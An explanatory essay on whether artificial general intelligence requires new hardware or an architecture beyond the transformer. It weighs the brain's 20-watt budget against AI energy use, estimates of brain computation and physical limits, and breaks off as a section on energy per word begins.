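# Does General Intelligence Need New Hardware or an Architecture Beyond the Transformer? The Evidence from the Brain's Efficiency

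## What does the argument from the brain's 20 watts claim?

The human brain draws about 20 watts of power, roughly as much as a light bulb, while the computers behind leading AI systems fill data centres and draw megawatts. Engineers have compared the two for decades, and some researchers now argue from the gap that machines lack something brains have, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must wait until someone supplies it. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, including learning new work. Some of these researchers look for the missing thing in the hardware and others in the architecture. A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it performs and how they connect, as distinct from what the network learns. Most large language models share one architecture, the transformer.

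Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. They put the electricity for training one leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours and write that "a human brain performs vastly more diverse computation on roughly 20 W." They argue that "the root cause is architectural."

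Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
3. AI systems use far more power, and they are not yet generally intelligent.
4. So machines lack something in the brain's substrate (the physical material that does the computing) or in its organisation.
5. So general intelligence must wait until machines have it.

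Hardly anyone disputes the 20-watt figure, though a few people dispute that brains are generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. The bigger problem is that the argument infers ability from efficiency. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), the chip designer Carver Mead remarked that an electronic wristwatch did far more computation than the ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s. The ENIAC wasted energy because it ran on vacuum tubes, and its inefficiency is not evidence that it lacked some special kind of arithmetic.

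The argument also needs the premise that whatever makes the brain energy-efficient also makes it intelligent. Zador and colleagues give reasons to believe this. Only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, and Zador and colleagues argue that this sparse activity carries more information per spike and resists noise better. They also credit the brain's dense feedback connections with letting it refine an interpretation over several passes. These benefits are plausible, but they don't show that intelligence requires these features. Transformers are some evidence that it doesn't, since they are surprisingly powerful and very unlike a brain, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* observes.

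### How a transformer produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw on other positions, and a second calculation then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens normally takes about 500 passes through the model.

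Most of the computation in a pass is multiplication by weights, which are numbers that set how much one input counts towards an output. The idea goes back to the perceptron of 1958. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) explains that the perceptron learned by adjusting its weights based on whether its predictions were accurate. Training a transformer follows the same principle on a much larger scale. The model predicts the next token, a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error, and every weight shifts slightly. Developers generally freeze the weights after training. Running the finished model is called inference.

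Both jobs usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. The weights sit in memory next to the processor, and the chip has to fetch them for each pass, which takes far more energy than multiplying them. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) lists 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 16-bit numbers and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one access to memory off the chip. The stacked memory that AI chips use cuts the energy per access about fourfold, but an access still uses hundreds of times as much energy as the multiplication.

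By Hennessy's figures, Google's seventh-generation TPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough for 96 billion weights at two bytes each, so a model with a trillion weights needs about eleven chips. The chip can perform some 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Producing a token for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, so serving one user at a time would leave most of the chip idle. Operators therefore serve many requests at once and share each fetch among them, a practice called batching.

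In the brain, synapses (the junctions between neurons) both store information and take part in computing, so there is much less data to fetch. Zador and colleagues call the root cause "architectural", meaning both that the hardware separates memory from the processor and that the transformer network multiplies through billions of weights at every step, whatever the input. An engineer could change either the hardware or the network alone. The criticism of the network is also too broad, because "mixture of experts" models use only some of their weights for each token. Hennessy describes them as having the accuracy of a larger model with the computation of a smaller one.

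### Why watts alone do not compare two machines

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Comparing two machines by their watts alone is like comparing two cars by the fuel they burn per minute, ignoring how far they went. If a person takes 20 minutes to write a letter, their brain, at 20 watts, uses 24,000 joules. If a server drawing 2,000 watts writes the same letter in ten seconds, it uses 20,000 joules, slightly less than the brain, although it draws a hundred times the power. If it writes fifty letters in those ten seconds, each letter takes 400 joules. The server's numbers are invented, and only measurement can show how the two compare on real tasks.

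Training complicates the comparison further. Fifty gigawatt-hours would run about 14,000 brains from birth to age twenty. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has answered such comparisons by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, treats as a defence of AI's energy use. The neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov raised a harder question with Quanta Magazine, which is whether the brain's training should include hundreds of millions of years of evolution or only one lifetime of learning. A trained model, unlike a trained person, can also be copied. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noted that every customer's copy of a program is "born" fully educated. Shared among a million users, 50 gigawatt-hours comes to 50 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in three and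 a half months.

The size of the gap also depends on how much of the machine is counted. Mead estimated that a 1990 microprocessor used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation and a whole computer about 10⁻⁵, so measuring the whole computer made the same technology look a hundred times worse. Recent comparisons are no more careful. Hennessy puts a data centre at 1,000 to 10,000 times the brain's power, which would be 20 to 200 kilowatts. *Creating Intelligence* (2026), which uses the gap to argue that AGI will follow different computational rules, refers to megawatts, and a single megawatt would power 50,000 brains. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) sensibly argues that such comparisons are meaningful only when they state the boundary, the period and the energy uses counted.

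### Three conclusions, and three meanings of "need"

People draw at least three conclusions from the brain's 20 watts: that AGI needs new hardware, that it needs a new architecture, and that either change would merely make AI cheaper. The word "need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that without the change AGI would be impossible, that it would be possible but unaffordable, or only that it would arrive later.

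| Conclusion | Impossible without it | Unaffordable without it | Later without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | Present kinds of chip cannot carry out some computation that general intelligence requires. | They can, but at a price, or with a power supply, that nobody can manage. | They get there, but better chips would get there sooner. |
| New architecture | No transformer of any size can do some of the work people do. | A transformer could, but only with more data or computing than anyone can buy. | Improved transformers get there, but a better design would get there sooner. |
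| Cheaper only | Denied. | Denied, though better designs lower the bill. | Possibly, since savings pay for more experiments. |

Energy use alone cannot establish any claim in the "impossible" column, because a machine that uses a million times more energy than it needs still computes. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that there is "no way a neural network could ever operate" on 20 watts. He may be right, but a network that runs on 20 megawatts could still be intelligent.

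Those who do say "impossible" give reasons other than the brain's efficiency. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) holds that AGI "cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms regardless of scale" because such networks are static and cannot restructure themselves. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, is more careful in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026): if AGI requires a fundamentally different approach, then making transformers larger will never reach it. That is true, but it leaves open whether AGI does require a different approach. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, regards large language models as a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), and has founded a company to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. His evidence concerns learning. He said in Seoul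 in October that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. His remarks, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), are about what AI should learn to predict and do not mention chips.

The energy gap bears directly on cost, but even there it proves less than one might expect. At the top of Hennessy's range, a machine with 10,000 times the brain's power draws 200 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $20 an hour, which is less than many people cost to employ, though this leaves out the price of the chips.

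AGI could cost more to run if it needs far larger models. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) argues that it might, based on the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Biological neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, so human-level intelligence might take 10¹⁵ weights, or even 10¹⁸ or more, compared with about 10¹² now. The paper proposes building the network permanently into the hardware, but explicitly leaves open whether such large models are necessary. By Hennessy's figures, 10¹⁵ weights would fit in the memory of about 10,400 of Google's chips, slightly more than the 9,216 that Google already links into one unit, while 10¹⁸ weights would take about ten million chips.

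Zador and colleagues accept that enlarging current systems may keep producing gains, but they doubt that this alone will close the gaps they describe. They want alternatives ready whether the present approach "plateaus in three years or in fifteen". Hennessy also thinks simple scaling is unlikely to achieve AGI, and calls for new algorithms, models, architectures and chip technology, without ranking them. Riaz supports the modest conclusion in the September 2026 article *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, and expects brain-inspired chips to work alongside GPUs in jobs where efficiency is decisive, such as low-power cameras and sensors.

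### What counts as general intelligence

Definitions of AGI differ, and some nearly settle the question in advance. Hennessy's slides describe AGI as broad reasoning at the level of a human expert. This doesn't require a body or lasting memory, so a model with frozen weights could in principle qualify.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a more demanding definition in *A Definition of AGI*, under which an AGI must match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that an uneven system fails this kind of definition however strong its best abilities are,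 because the definition requires parity across all of them. So a model that cannot retain what it learns after training falls short by definition. It remains open whether the remedy is a new architecture or just a good system of notes around an old one.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also speaks of cognitive tasks, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects that this excludes skills like locomotion. The paper proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. Zador and colleagues list physical interaction first among the failings of current AI, saying that it can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table. If general intelligence includes such physical tasks, energy use affects more than the electricity bill. A robot has to carry its battery, so a computer that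 draws kilowatts is a poor fit unless it can sit in a distant data centre and the robot can tolerate the delay.

### Where the argument came from

Mead made the original case for new hardware in 1990. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, or about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. A microprocessor used 10⁻⁷ joules per operation, so by his estimate the brain was a billion times more efficient. (The factor drops to about 50 million if the brain uses 20 watts.) He expected digital chips to become another hundred times more efficient before they reached fundamental limits. They would then still need 10 megawatts to match the brain's rate.

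Mead also worked out why an operation used about a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. Charging the wires between transistors accounted for a factor of 100, and using some 10,000 transistors for each operation accounted for a factor of 10,000. Engineers could reduce the wiring loss by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. To use fewer transistors per operation, Mead wanted circuits that compute with the physics of the device. For instance, currents that meet at a wire add up without logic gates. His group built artificial retinas this way, and he reported that such analogue systems, which he called neuromorphic, used 10,000 times less power than comparable digital ones.

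Mead saw no "magic" in the nervous system, and thought electronics could emulate anything it does once people understood the principles. His objection to digital machines was the energy they used. Even that objection needs revising, because digital chips now use less than the minimum he gave, about 10⁻⁹ joules per operation. In Hennessy's table, a 32-bit multiplication uses at most 50 picojoules, including control and register access, which is about a twentieth of Mead's figure.

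Others saw the brain as a reason for confidence in ordinary computers. In the early 1970s Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing machines were already sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec, who was trying to get a computer to see in stereo, thought the machines were far too weak, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). But he thought they lacked speed and memory, which he expected the industry's normal progress to supply in cheap machines by the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has by around 2023, but he warned that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software mattered as much.

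McCarthy's view still has supporters. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that one gaming GPU may do enough arithmetic for AGI. A commenter replies that a GPU would need about a thousand times more, because it handles the brain's sparse connections so badly. Older estimates of the brain's computing power also differed widely. Moravec put it at the equivalent of 10¹⁴ computer instructions a second, and Kurzweil at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

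## How much computing does the brain do on 20 watts, and how near is that to physical limits?

The figure of 20 watts comes from the amount of glucose the brain burns. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites an estimate of 77 milligrams a minute for a young adult. Burning that much glucose releases about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. Neural tissue can also get energy from some amino acids, but glucose supplies the vast majority (*How Much Energy Does It Take to Think*, Quanta Magazine, 2025).

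The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight. According to *The restless brain*, it uses 20% of all the energy the body consumes, and in children the share is nearer half. A review by Jamadar's laboratory, described in Quanta Magazine, found that a brain performing active tasks uses just 5% more energy than a resting one. The brain therefore draws close to 20 watts whether it is resting or working on a hard problem, and we can't tell from that total how much energy a single thought uses.

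A human neuron runs on roughly the same energy as a rodent's. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. This makes it harder to argue that the brain's efficiency explains its intelligence.

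### What the energy pays for

A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping ions (charged atoms) through it. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon. At each synapse the spike can release a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the next neuron. The pumps then move the ions back, powered by ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. Most of the energy the brain uses for signalling goes into this pumping.

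Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated that in rodents 47% of signalling energy goes to spikes, 34% to the currents that transmitters set off in receiving neurons, and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. They had assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs, a figure from the squid's giant axon. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, let in only 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the budget with this figure. The share for spikes fell to 21%, while the share for currents in receiving neurons rose to 50% and the share for the resting voltage to 20%. These shares exclude housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, which uses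 25% to 50% of the brain's total energy.

Lennie used the 2001 energy estimates to work out how often human neurons can fire on the energy available. The human cortex uses about 44% of the brain's glucose, enough to make 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. About half of these go to work unrelated to signalling. Holding neurons and glia (the brain's other cells) at their resting voltage takes a further 38%, which leaves little more than a tenth for spikes and their effects. One spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, mostly because it sets off currents at thousands of synapses. The remaining energy is enough for each of the 19 billion cortical neurons to fire an average of 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds.

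If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one cortical neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment. At an average of 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Lennie also tried relatively extreme values for the estimate's inputs, chosen to reduce the energy used per spike, and the average rate was still below one spike a second. The correction by Howarth and colleagues would cut the energy per spike by about a quarter and raise the average to roughly 0.2 spikes a second. Electrode recordings often suggest higher rates (Attwell and Laughlin assumed four a second for rats), but electrodes detect busy neurons more easily than quiet ones.

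The share of the 20 watts that goes to computing depends on what counts as computing. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, count a neuron's combining of its inputs as computation and its sending of the result elsewhere as communication. They first put computation in the cortex at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at over 20 times as much. Their revised paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts. These figures cover only the energy supplied by ATP, so they leave out the energy in glucose that cells lose as heat when they make ATP.

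The split between computing and communication shows that brains, like chips, use far more energy to move information than to compute with it. The tenth of a watt used for computing could not support thought on its own, because neurons that could not send their results anywhere would be useless.

### Counting the brain's operations

Most estimates of how much computing the brain does are in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does each second. Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform cognitive tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. This approach doesn't assume that neurons do arithmetic.

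His main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to estimate what it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Most of the work happens at synapses, because there are thousands of them for every neuron. The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
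| FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The range for spikes fits Lennie's energy budget well. The last input is the least certain. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total, while a hundred would leave room to model how the effect builds up and fades and how the synapse changes with use. Because the errors in the three inputs multiply, the top of the resulting range is 10,000 times the bottom.

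Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One was the functional method, which starts with the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales up to the whole. Moravec had used this method to reach his older figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He judged that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion takes about a billion instructions a second, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger. This estimate is uncertain because nobody knows whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina, or whether the program does everything the retina does. Carlsmith also tried scaling up from image-recognition networks and the visual cortex, and took the result as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low. Newer neural-network models of retinal neurons implied higher numbers, but he gave them even less weight.

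Carlsmith's communication method uses the amount of information the brain moves around to estimate its computing capacity. This could turn out to be the most informative method, given how much of the cortex's energy goes to communication. But Carlsmith did not vet the existing estimates and included them mainly to prompt more work. He also used a limit from physics, discussed below.

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He called the calculations back-of-the-envelope and warned that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also suspected that the people who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

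Even in 2020, hardware covered most of this range. Carlsmith listed a single GPU, the V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for around $1 billion. These figures don't show that either machine could match a brain, because his estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, which is often not the case. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a human-sized brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than raw processing power does.

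Carlsmith also set aside the difficulty of writing or training the software, which may be the larger problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models of the worm can now reproduce specific behaviours, but they still describe working out function from structure as an unsolved problem. Computers have had more than enough power to simulate 302 neurons for decades, so the obstacle in the worm's case has been a lack of knowledge.

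### Could the true figure be much higher or lower?

The strongest reason to suspect a higher figure is that a single neuron may do far more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, contain channels that respond to combinations of inputs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. They needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer was enough.

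Using an early version of their paper, Carlsmith calculated that such a network performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of the neuron's activity. Running one for each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times his central estimate.

That is a reason to take single neurons seriously, but it is weak evidence that intelligence requires 10²¹ FLOP/s. The experiment found a network that was big enough, not necessarily the smallest one that would work. It also aimed to match the timing of every spike, but a brain might work just as well with less precise neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation, which reproduces a system's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, from simulation, which only has to give the same outputs. A machine would not need to emulate or simulate any particular brain to match people at cognitive work.

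Neurons may also be complex more because it saves energy than because it adds intelligence. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial networks active dendrites so that each unit computes more locally and sends less data. If real dendrites evolved for the same reason, an engineer whose hardware needs less energy for communication might get the same result from a larger number of simpler units.

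Carlsmith lists other things in the brain that might also need counting: chemicals that spread between cells, glia, direct electrical connections between neurons, the electric fields around them, and blood flow. A chemical that drifts through tissue for seconds and affects many cells at once would add little, because a computer would rarely need to update it. Fast computation inside individual molecules would add a great deal, but nobody has shown that the brain relies on it. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details matter.

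Recent estimates have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has "no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸. It assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which would take more energy than the body could supply. With Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, the same calculation gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

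There are also good reasons to suspect a lower figure. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, suggests that one gaming GPU may be enough. Byrnes argues that the brain's messy cells carry out some tidier algorithm, and that a computer needs to run only that algorithm. Similarly, simulating the physics of each transistor in a pocket calculator would take an enormous amount of arithmetic, but doing what the calculator does takes almost none.

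Nobody knows the brain's algorithm, and finding an algorithm inside a working machine is hard. Carlsmith cites a test by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor that they could observe and manipulate as they liked. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

Computers can also use methods that brains are too slow for. A neuron takes around ten milliseconds to gather a few spikes and pass a signal on, so a brain that recognises an object in a fraction of a second has time for only a few dozen steps in a row. There might be a way of recognising objects that takes 1,000 steps in a row but far fewer operations overall, which a computer could use even though a brain could not. It is unknown whether such shortcuts exist for most of what people do, and Carlsmith's methods would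 not detect them. He stated that his methods show which budgets are big enough, and that the minimum may be smaller.

### The least energy physics allows

Physics limits some kinds of computing regardless of how neurons work. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. A box divided in half by a partition can store one bit using a single gas molecule, which is in the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the volume has halved.

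A single molecule at temperature T in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The work needed to halve the volume from V is therefore:

∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

At a constant temperature the molecule's energy doesn't change, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. No method of erasure can release less heat, because turning two equally likely states into one lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much.

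Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, and Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. That makes the Landauer limit about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. On 20 watts, a brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

If each FLOP in a computer that matches the brain corresponds to at least one bit that the brain erases, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s must be enough to match it. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that more would be needed, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident of this. But he didn't consider the argument conclusive, and it has gaps. A computation that never erases anything can in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, although nobody has shown that neurons work this way. Some physical processes also use very little energy but take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

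The limit is more useful as a check on the higher estimates. A molecule of ATP releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If the brain did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it would have to perform about four operations per molecule, even if every joule went into computing. Cells seem far less efficient than that, since by Lennie's figures a spike uses about 137,000 ATP molecules for each synapse it reaches. So most of the 10²¹ FLOP/s is probably the computation an artificial network needs to imitate neurons, rather than work the neurons do themselves.

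At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, nearly seven million times the Landauer limit. Lennie's figure for the energy used per synapse is similar, at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The brain therefore appears to operate very far from the limits of physics.

### Cannell's case that the brain is close to the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this comparison is misleading. He thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that any machine of its size and general kind could achieve. If so, he expects computers to match the brain only when ordinary chips have little room left to improve, and the most economical AI to resemble a brain.

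Cannell starts by arguing that a computer operating at the Landauer limit would be useless. In a standard approximation, heat will flip a bit held by an energy barrier E with a probability of e^(−E/kT). Setting E to the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, gives a probability of one half, which makes the bit's value random. Reliable storage needs a much higher barrier. Cannell uses about one electronvolt for reliable bits, or about 50 times the Landauer limit, and about 0.1 electronvolts for unreliable ones.

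Cannell then applies the same reasoning to wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and counts one unit of bit energy for every tile a signal crosses. This gives around 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) to send one bit a millimetre at one volt, and 10 femtojoules at a tenth of a volt with heavy error correction. Real chips use similar amounts. Using a total wiring length of around a billion metres and an average of 10 bits a second, he calculates that the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for communication. Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex actually uses 3.5 watts for communication, which is 3.5 to 35 times that minimum.

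Cannell calculates the energy used by synapses separately, treating each synapse as an analogue multiplier whose output is the number of ions that flow. Random variation in a flow of N ions is about √N, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many ions. Eight bits takes about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, ions, which he rounds up to 100,000 to allow for noise. At a tenth of an electronvolt per ion, that is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. For the whole brain he again gets between 0.1 and 1 watt, out of a total power that he puts at 10 watts instead of the usual 20.

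This explains most of the apparent gap of several million. If a synaptic operation needs 100,000 ions, and each ion needs a few times the Landauer energy to rise above the noise, any device that computes this way must use at least several hundred thousand times the Landauer energy per operation. Cannell also criticises Carlsmith for including too many poorly informed estimates and ignoring the energy that wiring uses. He prefers to multiply the number of synapses by half a spike a second and one to ten operations per spike. With the 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses he uses elsewhere, that gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is fairly close to Carlsmith's estimate.

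Two of Cannell's inputs look generous to the brain, because they raise the theoretical minimum and so make the brain appear closer to it. The first is eight-bit precision for synapses. Measurements he cites for the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest about five bits, which would need only about 1,000 ions and a sixty-fourth of the energy. He replies that synapses vary and that the most precise ones dominate the total. The second is the rate of 10 bits a second. At Lennie's average firing rate, each spike would have to carry about 60 bits to reach that rate, but even a receiver that timed every spike to the millisecond could extract at most about 14.

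### The dispute over wires

The sharpest objections were to the wire model, which one commenter with a background in condensed-matter physics called non-physical. Electrons in a metal behave as waves and can pass through a regular crystal without bumping into each atom, so physics doesn't require a signal to lose a set amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. Wires on chips lose energy largely because the circuit has to charge and discharge them. The energy stored in a charged wire is ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. With the commenter's rough figure of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, a wire charged to one volt stores 65 femtojoules per millimetre.

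Cannell pointed out that his tiles imply almost exactly the same capacitance, and said the chance of a coincidence was "essentially epsilon", meaning practically zero. He accepted that a wire doesn't strictly need one electron per nanometre, but thought that wires with fewer would need higher voltages to work reliably.

The tile model and the standard formula agree only near one volt, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Energy rises in proportion to the voltage in the tile model, but with the voltage squared in the standard formula. At a tenth of a volt, about the size of a spike, the tile model gives 10 femtojoules per millimetre and the standard formula gives 0.65.

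Ordinary network cable is another counterexample. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link can run for 100 metres over copper and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including all the electronics, with a signal of around 2.5 volts. Under the tile model, it should use at least 100 femtojoules. The cable uses less because it is thick, and a brain has no room for a billion metres of thick cable. Cannell acknowledges in a note to his post that a wire's width, speed and energy use trade off against each other. His limit may therefore still be a fair guide for thin, tightly packed wires, but it would then be an engineering limit rather than a thermodynamic one.

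Lennie's energy estimates, as corrected by Howarth and colleagues, imply that a spike uses about 200 femtojoules per millimetre of cortical axon. That is 20 times the tile model's figure for a tenth of a volt and about 300 times the figure from the standard capacitance formula. A spike can carry several bits, which would shrink both gaps. Cannell's "within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so" is therefore about right under his tile model, but about 15 times too favourable to the brain under the capacitance formula.

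Critics also disputed Cannell's argument about heat. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it cooled only by radiating from its surface. But in brains and computers, blood or water carries the heat to a larger surface elsewhere. One commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts. Another objection concerned the energy needed for reliability. A device needs a high energy barrier to protect a bit, but in principle it doesn't have to dissipate all of that energy each time the bit changes.

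Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation falls short of the ideal number of bits per joule by a factor of 10⁸. This does not directly contradict Cannell, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed, and the brain looks closer to optimal when more of its design is taken as given. Levy and Calvert derive their ideal from what they call "the simplest physical viewpoint", but they argue that the neuron's high energy use is optimal once communication is accounted for. Cannell fixes the brain's size, wiring layout and synaptic precision, and asks how much better another machine could do within those constraints.

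None of these calculations measures how efficiently the brain thinks. A brain could use the least energy physically possible for each synaptic operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than a task needs. One reader complained that Cannell had in effect judged the brain by how efficiently it simulates itself. Cannell replies that evolution and AI engineers have arrived at similar designs by different routes, for example in the early stages of vision, which suggests that neither has missed a much better design. Others thought this was weak evidence, because AI engineers took many of their ideas from the brain.

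Cannell considers the brain nearly optimal, but on his account today's chips are still adequate. He estimates that a single 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs together could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once. The cluster would draw about a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy, and he put the cost of power and cooling at around $2,000 a year per copy. He thinks we still lack knowledge of the brain's algorithms.

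## Are brains still more energy-efficient than AI systems?

Whether brains are still more energy-efficient depends on the unit of comparison. Large AI services already use about as much energy as a human brain to produce a word of text, or less. A model that serves one person at a time usually uses more energy per word than a brain. A coding agent can use as much energy on one task as a brain uses in a working day, and training a leading model takes thousands of times the energy a brain uses while growing up.

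### Energy per word

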